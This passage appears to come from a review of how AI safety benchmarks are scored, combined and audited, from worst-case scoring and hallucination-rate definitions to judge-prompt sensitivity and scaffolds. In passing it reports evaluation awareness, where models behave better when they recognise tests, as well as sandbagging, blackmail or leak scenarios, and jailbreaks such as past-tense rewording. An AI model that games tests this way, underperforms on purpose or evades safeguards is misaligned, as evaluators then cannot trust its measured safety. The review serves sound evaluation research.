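To calculate this dashboard's "worst case" score, the pipeline takes the model's lowest score on each item across the rewordings and the scenario, then averages those minimums over all the items. A model that fails badly at one kind of cyber task and does well at everything else can therefore still get a good worst-case score.

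Switching from average to worst-case scores lowers the results by between 14 and 37 points out of 100. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average 72.4, but Llama's worst-case score is 35.8 and Gemma's is 50.3. GPT 5.6 Sol and GPT-oss-120b swap ranks, but they are less than a point apart on both measures, so the swap could easily be noise.

Some fall is inevitable, because a model that passes each of five versions of an item 90% of the time, with failures purely at random, will pass all five only 59% of the time. The lower figure is still informative about deliberate misuse, since an attacker who can keep rewording a request benefits from random lapses as much as from systematic ones. It is less informative about ordinary users, who mostly ask once.

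A minimum is also more sensitive than an average to faulty test items, because a single faulty rewrite determines the minimum whenever it produces the lowest score. A human rater checked 96 of the rewritten items and judged that 83% tested the same harm as the original. For harmful manipulation, only half of the paraphrases and changes of tone did.

The dashboard also has a slider that combines a model's safety score *s* with its capability *c*, both out of 100, as a weighted geometric mean:

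score(*w*) = *s*¹⁻ʷ × (100 − *c*)ʷ

At *w* = 0 the combined score depends only on safety, and at *w* = 1 it depends only on lack of capability. Suppose a capable model scores 85 for safety and 60 for capability, and a weaker one scores 45 and 15. At *w* = 0.5, the capable model's combined score is 58 and the weaker model's is 62, so the less safe model ranks as less risky because it can do less. That ranking is reasonable for weapons risk. It would be perverse for a chatbot that comforts distressed teenagers, because a lack of ability is part of the danger in that use.

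The effect of a geometric mean also depends on whether higher numbers mean more safety or more harm. One very low value pulls the mean down sharply, which makes a model look worse if the values are safety scores but better if they are harm rates. A beats B in the table above because one very low harm rate pulls down its mean. If A caused no harm at all in tutoring, its geometric mean would be zero however many people its health advice injured.

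### Tail measures

All the methods so far use expected rates, but a company or a government may care more about a very bad year. Value at risk, a measure from finance, is the level that losses will stay at or below with a stated probability, often 95%. It is one point on the curve that Kaplan and Garrick wanted to keep in full.

Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, applies the idea to an attack in which criminals tamper with a hiring system's data so that it favours men. With illustrative inputs for the number of attacks, the strength of the defences and the size of fines, 1,000 simulations gave a mean annual loss of $55,884. A tenth of the simulated losses were above $87,879. Enríquez found the extremes of the distribution unstable, so he cut off the lowest and highest tenths and reported a "worst annual loss" of $81,589 at the 95% level, although more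 than a tenth of the simulated years had larger losses. Trimming the extremes can make sense when estimating a typical loss, but it removes the losses that a tail measure is meant to capture.

Even without trimming, value at risk can miss a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 3% chance each year of contributing to a billion-dollar disaster and otherwise causes no losses. Its 95% value at risk is zero, and would still be zero if the disaster cost a trillion dollars. Conditional value at risk, which Enríquez also mentions, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which here is $600 million. It is the better measure for rare disasters, but it requires knowing how likely and how large extreme losses are. There is little data on this for misuse of AI, so in practice the estimates rely on experts' assumptions.

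Tail measures also reflect whether failures happen together, which the expected total does not. If one fault makes a tutor, a coding tool and a health adviser all fail in the same week, the long-run average number of harms is the same as if they had failed at different times, but the worst week is much worse.

Publishing the uncombined profile leaves all these choices to the reader. In a survey of 21 people who tried the EuroSafeAI dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The respondents were volunteers reporting on their own understanding, so the figures are a rough guide at best, but they suggest that readers need more than a table and a switch. A sensible compromise is to publish the profile with one or two totals and the weights used to calculate them, and to keep irreversible harms out of any average in which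 a good tutoring score could offset them.

### Weighting refusals by what people ask

Most benchmarks count each category of harmful request equally, although people ask for some things far more often than others. Yu and colleagues, whose review of 210 safety benchmarks comes up in the next section, propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real conversations

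This is the exposure formula with failure to refuse in place of harm and without severity. The paper's example uses Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. The model dates from March 2024, so the numbers illustrate the method but don't measure the safety of current models.

The main table in their paper contains a mistake. It gives refusal rates of 80.6% for violence and extremism and 84.8% for sexual content, with results of 0.0115 and 0.0012. Those results don't follow from those inputs. The formula gives about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content, which reverses their order. A longer table in the appendix explains why: the two categories' refusal rates and results have changed places. Here are the figures with the appendix's refusal rates, per 10,000 queries:

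| Category | Requests | Refusal rate | Requests not refused | Result in the paper's main table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5 | 97.8% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 14 | 95.1% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Violence and extremism | 79 | 84.8% | 12 | 115 |
| Sexual content | 593 | 80.6% | 115 | 12 |

The general point still holds after the correction. The refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98%, but the number of requests that get through varies about a thousandfold. But a developer who relied on the main table would have worked on the wrong category.

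Weighting by prevalence preserves the ranking of models within a category, because it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. Yu and colleagues write that their weighting preserves the ranking of models, but their own data show that it can change the ranking on totals. Across these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of requests on a plain average and Llama 3 8B refused 82.9%, so Opus looks safer. Weighted by prevalence, Opus fails to refuse about 200 requests per 10,000 queries and Llama about 137, because people often ask for sexual content and Opus refused those requests less often than Llama did. Opus looks safer again if harms in the other three categories are counted as more than about 15 times as bad as those from sexual content.

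The formula also makes the doubtful assumption that every non-refusal is harmful. An answered request for sexual content may produce a tame love scene between adults. If, for illustration, 1 in 20 of Haiku's answers about sex and half of its answers about violence do harm, the counts become 5.8 and 6, which puts violence narrowly ahead after all. With self-harm, the formula can make the opposite error of counting a harmful refusal as harmless, since a curt refusal may be the worst reply to someone in distress.

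Another assumption is that test prompts resemble real ones. Yu and colleagues note that a label such as "violent wrongdoing" covers both people planning an attack and people writing a thriller. If a benchmark contains mostly planning requests and real traffic is mostly fiction, multiplying the benchmark's refusal rate by the category's prevalence applies a rate measured on one population to a different one. The researchers also warn that WildChat is a biased sample and say they are looking for a qualitative pattern, not a precise estimate.

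Emmerson and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the form of a prompt affects safety scores. On the plain published prompts, Qwen 3.7 Flash scored 81.2 for safety and GPT 5.6 Sol scored 79.9. In the realistic scenarios, Qwen fell to 64.3 and GPT rose to 88.1. Because the models moved in opposite directions, no single correction factor could convert plain-prompt scores into scenario scores. A language model wrote the scenarios, so they aren't samples of real use either, but the results show that a refusal rate from plain prompts is unreliable as a factor in a combined figure.

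### Which cases count

Changing the denominator of a rate can change which model looks worse. Yu and colleagues estimate the potential harm from chatbots' replies to American teenagers in several kinds of mental-health crisis, grading the replies on skills such as empathy instead of counting refusals. For suicide attempts that cause injury, GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the "good" standard in 12.5% of replies, but the estimated monthly burden of harm was about 14 times as high for GPT, mainly because Yu and colleagues assume that ChatGPT has 59% of such use and Claude 3%. ChatGPT therefore has about 20 times as much use but only 14 times the harm, so the estimated harm per conversation is about 40% higher for Claude. A health agency deciding where to intervene first should probably look at the total, while a parent choosing a chatbot should look at the harm per conversation.

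OpenAI's older chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows a similar reversal. In it, 12.7% of factual claims by OpenAI's o3 model were wrong, against 12.9% for GPT-4o, but 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major error, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. One likely reason is that o3 made more claims per response, which gave it more chances to get one wrong.

The "hallucination rate" that Artificial Analysis publishes is especially easy to misread. Its test, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions and sorts the replies into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. Jackson, Keating and colleagues defined the rate in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) as

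incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it shows how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often its answers are false. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy on this test, although the model's hallucination rate was 59%.

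The model with the highest accuracy shows how large the gap can be. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% at its top setting and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so about 12% of its answers must be incorrect. That leaves 21% of questions without a correct answer, and 12 out of 21 is 57%. Compare it with an invented, more cautious model that gets 40% right and 18% wrong and declines the rest:

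| Share of false answers among | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12% | 18% |
| Questions the model answers | about 13% | 31% |
| Questions it does not get right | 57% | 30% |

The cautious model looks better only in the last row, which measures whether a model admits ignorance. That matters a lot to someone who can't check the answer. But a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the results page, at 8%.

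Sources also use the term "hallucination rate" differently. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses it for false answers as a share of all questions, the first row of the table. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Artificial Analysis's rate as a share of all answers. But it reports a model with 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which cannot both be shares of all answers because they add up to 142%.

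Changes over time need the same care. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as GPT-5.6 Sol, because the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51%. The claim is fair here because accuracy did not fall, so false answers as a share of all questions must have dropped by at least the same proportion. If accuracy had fallen sharply, the rate could have improved while users received just as many false answers.

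In the exposure formula, the rate and the exposure have to refer to the same occasions. Suppose people ask Claude Fable 5.2 a million questions as hard as those in the test. The 57% rate applies only to the 210,000 questions that the model would not get right, which gives about 120,000 false answers. Applying it to all million questions would give 570,000, nearly five times too many. Even 120,000 is probably too high for everyday traffic, because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy for current models, and people ask chatbots plenty of easy questions.

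## What audits of safety benchmarks have found

Most of the rates that go into such totals come from safety benchmarks. Several research groups have audited these benchmarks, some by reviewing how developers designed them and others by comparing the scores of dozens of models.

### What the tests leave out

Yu and colleagues sorted 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they cover. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for known risks, using inputs chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of a known type of failure, for instance by using a program to alter a prompt repeatedly until it bypasses the model's safeguards. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers rarely check, such as the drop in performance when inputs stop resembling the training data. Only two look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

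That last figure is a less serious criticism than it seems, since a fixed test can hardly include a danger that nobody has thought of. Fixed tests of known risks also help check whether an old fault has come back. However, only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

The scoring is also crude. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is the proportion of responses that pass, so a mild insult and a working recipe for a nerve agent can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The rest rely on their developers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Anyone using these results in the exposure formula therefore has to get the severity term from elsewhere. 143 benchmarks also test only a single exchange, so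 they miss harms that build up over a long conversation. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

Language model benchmarks in general have similar weaknesses. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced such benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, meaning whether models behave as people intend. Most articles (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, typically for concepts such as "harmlessness". Only 53% of articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

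Only 16% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers often can't tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, so it provides little evidence about the tests that developers keep private.

### Is there one trait behind a refusal score?

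A benchmark with a clear definition can still measure several things at once. HELM Safety, a test suite from Stanford University, averages each model's results on five datasets into one score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the four of these datasets that might measure a single trait, harmful refusal, which is the tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

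Three of the four were saturated, meaning that nearly every model passes nearly every item. Their average pass rates were between 92% and 94%. An item that every model passes can't distinguish between models, and when pass rates are this high, random variation can easily hide the small differences that remain. If two models have true pass rates of 92% and 94%, a test of 100 items will put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Saturated datasets also make differences between models look smaller when scores are averaged. A model that scores 30 points lower on the one informative dataset loses only 6 points in a plain average of five.

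*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Even when a safety benchmark is saturated, a 7% failure rate on dangerous requests may be far too high. The pass rate still describes how models perform on the benchmark's items, though it is nearly useless for ranking them.

The remaining benchmark, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%. Stewart and colleagues analysed the responses of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 harmful requests placed in a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

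Their first test uses item response theory, a method from the study of exams. In its basic form, the probability that model *i* passes item *j* is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)))

where *θ*ᵢ is the model's level of the trait, *b*ⱼ is the item's difficulty and *a*ⱼ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If harmful refusal alone drives the responses, one *θ* per model should be enough to predict them. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several versions of the formula to the rest, and checked how well each version predicted the hidden ones. The best version with a single trait gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72% (converted here from the error measure in the paper). A version with three traits, one for each kind of item, reached 77%, and it won in all five random splits of the data.

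Copyright accounts for much of the difference. A model's level on direct requests correlates at 0.79 with its level on contextual ones, but only at 0.45 with its level on copyright. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what the model memorised, and much less on whether it classifies a request as harmful. When they removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one, but the typical probability rose only from about 75% to 76%. That comparison also used a single-trait formula that had done badly on the full set. There is therefore a strong case for reporting copyright separately, but a much weaker one for splitting up the rest.

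The second test compares models by developer. If two models have the same overall tendency to refuse, which company made them shouldn't affect how they respond to any particular item. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar overall refusal ability and found that the two groups still differed on 13 items. When they instead matched models on their scores for each kind of item, only one of these differences remained. This is consistent with the overall score mixing different behaviours, but doesn't prove it, because the narrower scores use the same items and could absorb real differences between the companies.

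Both tests cover only one set of models and one way of scoring HarmBench, in which two language models act as judges and an item passes only if both give it full marks. For a buyer, a higher HarmBench score may mean that a model is better at refusing to help with crime, or just that it recites fewer song lyrics.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score can also rise because models become more capable overall. In 2024 Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score, and they called the resulting appearance of progress "safetywashing". In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks to find out more broadly which benchmarks rank models alike.

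Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models differently. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between rankings were frequently close to zero or negative. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more with capability tests than with one another. Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge also gave similar results, even when they were meant to measure different things.

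Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

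Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement between benchmarks as proof of bad design, because "bias" may cover several largely unrelated tendencies, in which case tests of it ought to disagree. Some benchmarks also behaved as intended. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, which is the problem that over-refusal tests are designed to detect.

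Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model 571 records of what an agent did and asks whether each is unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

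F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, labelling every record unsafe gives a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results had lower F1 scores, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A company that chose its monitoring model by F1 could therefore prefer a program that flags every record as unsafe. Such a program's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

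The scoring rule also affects how much R-Judge seems to overlap with capability. For the same answers, the correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, is 0.76 when R-Judge is scored by F1 and 0.71 when it is scored by balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 when it is scored by the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe.

The other benchmarks test the model as an agent. InjecAgent measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes. Here are four of the 18 models that have results on all three, on scales where 1 is safest:

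| Model | R-Judge: safe records called safe | InjecAgent: resistance to hidden instructions | AgentHarm: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Among the 18 models, a different one scores best in each column. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong, but none measures "agent safety" as a whole. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores on graduate-level science questions, has the top AgentHarm score, 0.89. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so some of that score may reflect incompetence. If so, the score could get worse as the model becomes more capable, even if its willingness to do harm stays the same.

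Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can easily mislead. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

The strongest link Wang and colleagues found was between AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, with a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for general knowledge. This is evidence that AgentHarm measures something beyond knowledge, but both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so their results should agree. The size of the correlation is also very uncertain. Resampling the companies that made the models gave a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Two models couldn't complete AgentHarm, and if both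 had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would have included zero.

### Do tests predict behaviour in use?

A benchmark that measures one clear trait may still fail to predict how a model behaves outside the test. Wang and colleagues compared the agent benchmarks with fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or leak secrets. After the same adjustment for knowledge, AgentHarm's correlation with good behaviour in these scenarios was only +0.13. The sample was too small to rule out a real link, and the scenarios are themselves tests. Still, these data provide little evidence that models that refuse to carry out crimes for users are also less likely to blackmail their employers.

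The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence published before December 2025 and was written by more than 100 experts. It uses the term "evaluation gap" for the mismatch between models' results in tests before release and their results in use. In one study it describes, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks were similar to those of more reliable models. In a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers over more than 300,000 real interactions.

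Neither example shows that testing before release is hopeless. Researchers found the warm models' errors by experiment, so a developer who thought to look could have found them too. Bengio and colleagues give no failure rate for the medical example, so it can't show how far the benchmarks were off. The stronger argument for an evaluation gap is that nobody can write tests for every use of a general-purpose model. Even rewording a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get past some safeguards.

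Another problem is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In a hypothetical example, a model recognises 80% of test scenarios as tests. It misbehaves in 1% of those, but in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real. The evaluator would measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.8%, while users who give it similar tasks would see a rate closer to 10%. A larger benchmark would only make the 2.8% estimate more precise. Bengio and colleagues also report experiments in which models underperformed on capability tests. This behaviour, known as sandbagging, could hide a dangerous skill.

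Recent assessments have run into the same difficulty. For example, Concordia found that DeepSeek V4 Pro often recognised the shutdown benchmark as a test. Signs of recognition don't prove that a model changed its behaviour. To find out whether it did, an evaluator would need to compare cases that the model recognised with similar cases that it didn't. Without that comparison, a high rate of misbehaviour is still a warning, but a low rate is weak evidence of safety if the model often recognises tests.

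### How developers see their own benchmarks

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks in industry or academia. The interviewees hoped their benchmarks would help people track progress, compare models and hold companies to account, but they often didn't know whether anyone used them. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but still didn't know whether any model developer had adopted it.

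The interviewees who worked in industry did not use published benchmarks in their safety evaluations. They relied on internal methods they could keep changing, such as user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. One interviewee thought companies often publish benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign.

Only one of the five developers regularly updated a benchmark. This developer assumed that AI companies would quickly add any published prompt to their training data, and so gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. The others knew that their tests would become outdated but had too little time, money or incentive to revise them. One developer had planned to maintain a benchmark but gave up for lack of feedback about its use.

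Benchmark developers differed over what to do when human raters disagree. One developer of a mental-health benchmark described holding training sessions and several rounds of labelling because even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. Another thought a benchmark should record the range of opinion because stereotypes, for example, differ between countries. Both approaches can be right, depending on why raters disagree. Training can fix disagreement caused by vague instructions, but if raters hold different values, forcing them to agree discards information.

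The study can't show how common these experiences are, because it drew on only five people, mostly recruited through the researchers' own contacts. But their account helps explain why 186 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed use fixed data. Li and colleagues want companies to describe their internal evaluations publicly, and suggest that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect feedback on how people use benchmarks. They also call for shared rules on when to revise or retire a benchmark.

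### Treating a benchmark as something that can fail

BenchRisk applies risk management to the benchmarks themselves. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead a user, along with 196 precautions. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1. A benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce either number.

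One failure, for example, is that AI developers can run the benchmark as often as they like and tune their models to it. This failure has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts its likelihood by 70%, which leaves a risk of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so a benchmark with restricted access gets 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gets these points because it restricts access, while WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, doesn't restrict access and gets none.

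McGregor and colleagues convert the points into scores out of 100 for comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. Scores are lowest for longevity, where AILuminate gets 75, the private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, gets 52, and the other 24 benchmarks all get 28 or less. The main remedy is to keep test items and scorers private, as Gray Swan does with its items, but academics are usually encouraged to publish their data. Openness may be reasonable for a benchmark meant for research. If companies or regulators will use the scores to make decisions, at least some items need to stay private, and someone independent of the developer should be able to inspect them.

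BenchRisk's scores are expert judgements. When five of its developers separately scored BBQ, their agreement was only moderate. AILuminate, which had the highest overall score, shares an author with BenchRisk. A list of precautions also cannot detect every flaw. BBQ scores 66 for correctness, the seventh-highest of the 26 benchmarks, although its accuracy score correlates more closely with reasoning than with bias. Desai and colleagues could discover this only by comparing the results of many models. They have published their data, so the developer of a new bias benchmark can run it on some of the same models and check, before release, whether it ranks them like a bias test or like a reasoning test.

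## Experiments that change the prompts, scorer, format or surrounding software

Researchers who compare finished benchmarks, as Desai and colleagues did, can find that two tests disagree but often can't tell why, because the tests differ in prompts, scorers and answer formats at once. In several 2026 experiments, researchers instead kept the models fixed and changed one part of the test at a time.

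### Five prompt sets and five scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) paired the prompts from each of five safety benchmarks with the scorers from all five. The benchmarks all draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect them to measure much the same thing. Khan and Hadfield-Menell gave the five prompt sets to 13 open models and ran all five scorers on every response, for a total of 25 combinations. Each model answered each prompt only once, so differences between scorers on the same prompt set cannot come from differences in the responses.

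Four of the models are widely used chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Three are "abliterated", meaning someone has edited their weights to remove their tendency to refuse. The other six are fine-tunes, meaning existing models that someone has trained further, in some cases on finance or medicine.

The table gives average results, where 1 means that the scorer called every response unsafe.

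| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Its own prompts | ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| HarmEval | A response that raises an ethical concern | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing response that isn't a refusal | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| HEx-PHI | A rating of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy violation | Average rating 2.5 | 0.29 |
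| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The rates in the last column all describe the same set of responses. Depending on the scorer, a developer could report that 97% or 12% of them were unsafe and describe the procedure accurately in either case. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave rates near the maximum on the other prompt sets. Because its rates varied so little from model to model, Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of the comparisons that depended on distinguishing between models.

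Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they swapped a benchmark's scorer and when they swapped its prompts. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for scorers and 0.099 for prompts. For scale, the four lower rates in the last column of the table have a standard deviation of about 0.14. Swapping the scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, with a one-sided *p*-value of 0.05, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

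The result may also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The prompt sets share a source, which probably makes them more alike than safety prompts in general, while the scorers' criteria range from "any answer" to "specific harmful details". The prompts might well have mattered more if the sets had covered topics as different as bias and bioweapons. The experiment does show that the scorer can change a safety score enormously, so a score published without its scorer is almost impossible to interpret.

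### Rewording the judge's instructions

The 5 × 5 experiment swapped whole scorers, so it can't separate the effect of the judge model from that of its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) varied only the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm.

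Some versions of the judge prompt asked for a claim-by-claim assessment of the response, and others asked for an overall verdict. Some gave the judge an expert persona. These deliberate differences affected the results less than incidental wording did. For DeepSeek V3, the harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 versions, and most of that range appeared between two versions that both used a persona and asked for a claim-by-claim assessment. The rate was 13.3% when the prompt addressed the judge as an "expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% when it addressed the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist".

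Much of the variation in the overall harmful rate comes from copyright requests. Across the 12 versions, the harmful rate on these requests varied by 39.6 percentage points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it can move the overall rate by about 10 points, while the other six categories together can move it by less than 3. All the versions define harm as "specific, actionable information" that enables the harmful behaviour. That definition fits instructions for a cyberattack much better than a paraphrased song lyric, which is another reason, besides the one Stewart and colleagues found, to report copyright separately.

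Zhang had no human labels for these responses, so the experiment shows that the versions disagree but not which of them is right.

### Testing whether benchmarks measure the same harm

Two benchmarks can also agree about overall safety but disagree about a particular harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked for this with the multitrait-multimethod test, published by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske in 1959. Suppose researchers measure both anxiety and anger by questionnaire and by observation. If the measurements are valid, the two measures of anxiety should agree more closely than the two questionnaires do. If the questionnaires agree more closely, their results may mostly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

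Here the traits are harm categories and the methods are benchmarks. For each category, Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models and calculated two average rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The convergent correlation compares different benchmarks' rankings for the same harm. The discriminant correlation compares one benchmark's rankings for different harms. A category passes if its convergent correlation is higher than its discriminant correlation.

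| Category | Convergent: same harm, different benchmark | Discriminant: different harm, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
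| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Fraud passes by the widest margin, only 0.029. With 13 models, a single correlation of this size is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction, so the order of the first six rows means little. The high discriminant correlations also show that a model that helps with fraud tends to help with most other things. This is expected because the group includes three models with their refusals removed, which would score near the unsafe end of almost any test. The fraud result is therefore good evidence that benchmarks rank these models similarly on fraud, but it only weakly supports treating resistance to fraud as a separate trait.

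The privacy gap is far larger and much less likely to be due to chance. A company that picked the best model for privacy on one benchmark would learn little about how that model would rank on another. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases. Some prompts ask how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only step-by-step instructions. Another request comes from someone who wants to find out another person's details by phone. Scorers differed on whether an answer should count against the model because of the stated intent, or only if it would work. A better judge model would not settle these disagreements, because they are about what a privacy harm is.

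Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe their analysis as exploratory. They matched categories by label, so two benchmarks' "privacy" prompts may cover different things. But Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern with more models and different tests. Rankings on BBQ's gender questions were closer to rankings on BBQ's race questions than to rankings on other benchmarks' gender questions.

### One model in three scaffolds

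People often use models inside scaffolds, which most safety benchmarks leave out. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models from February 2026, since superseded, both directly and in three scaffolds, and published the hypotheses before collecting the data. The main analysis covers 60,112 scored responses on four benchmarks:

- BBQ tests for social bias.
- TruthfulQA asks questions to which many people believe a false answer.
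- The sycophancy test describes a user with strong opinions and checks whether the model simply agrees with them.
- XSTest/OR-Bench mixes 375 harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous, with 125 harmful ones, and checks whether the model refuses only the harmful ones.

In direct use, the model receives the question and answers it. The ReAct scaffold lets it alternate between reasoning and using tools for up to five rounds. The only tools were a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the prompt, and the model used a tool in about a quarter of cases. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises any unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content it finds in the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise the answer once.

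In the map-reduce scaffold, one call to the model breaks the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, each answer one sub-question without access to the original question. A final call receives the original question and the workers' answers, and chooses the response.

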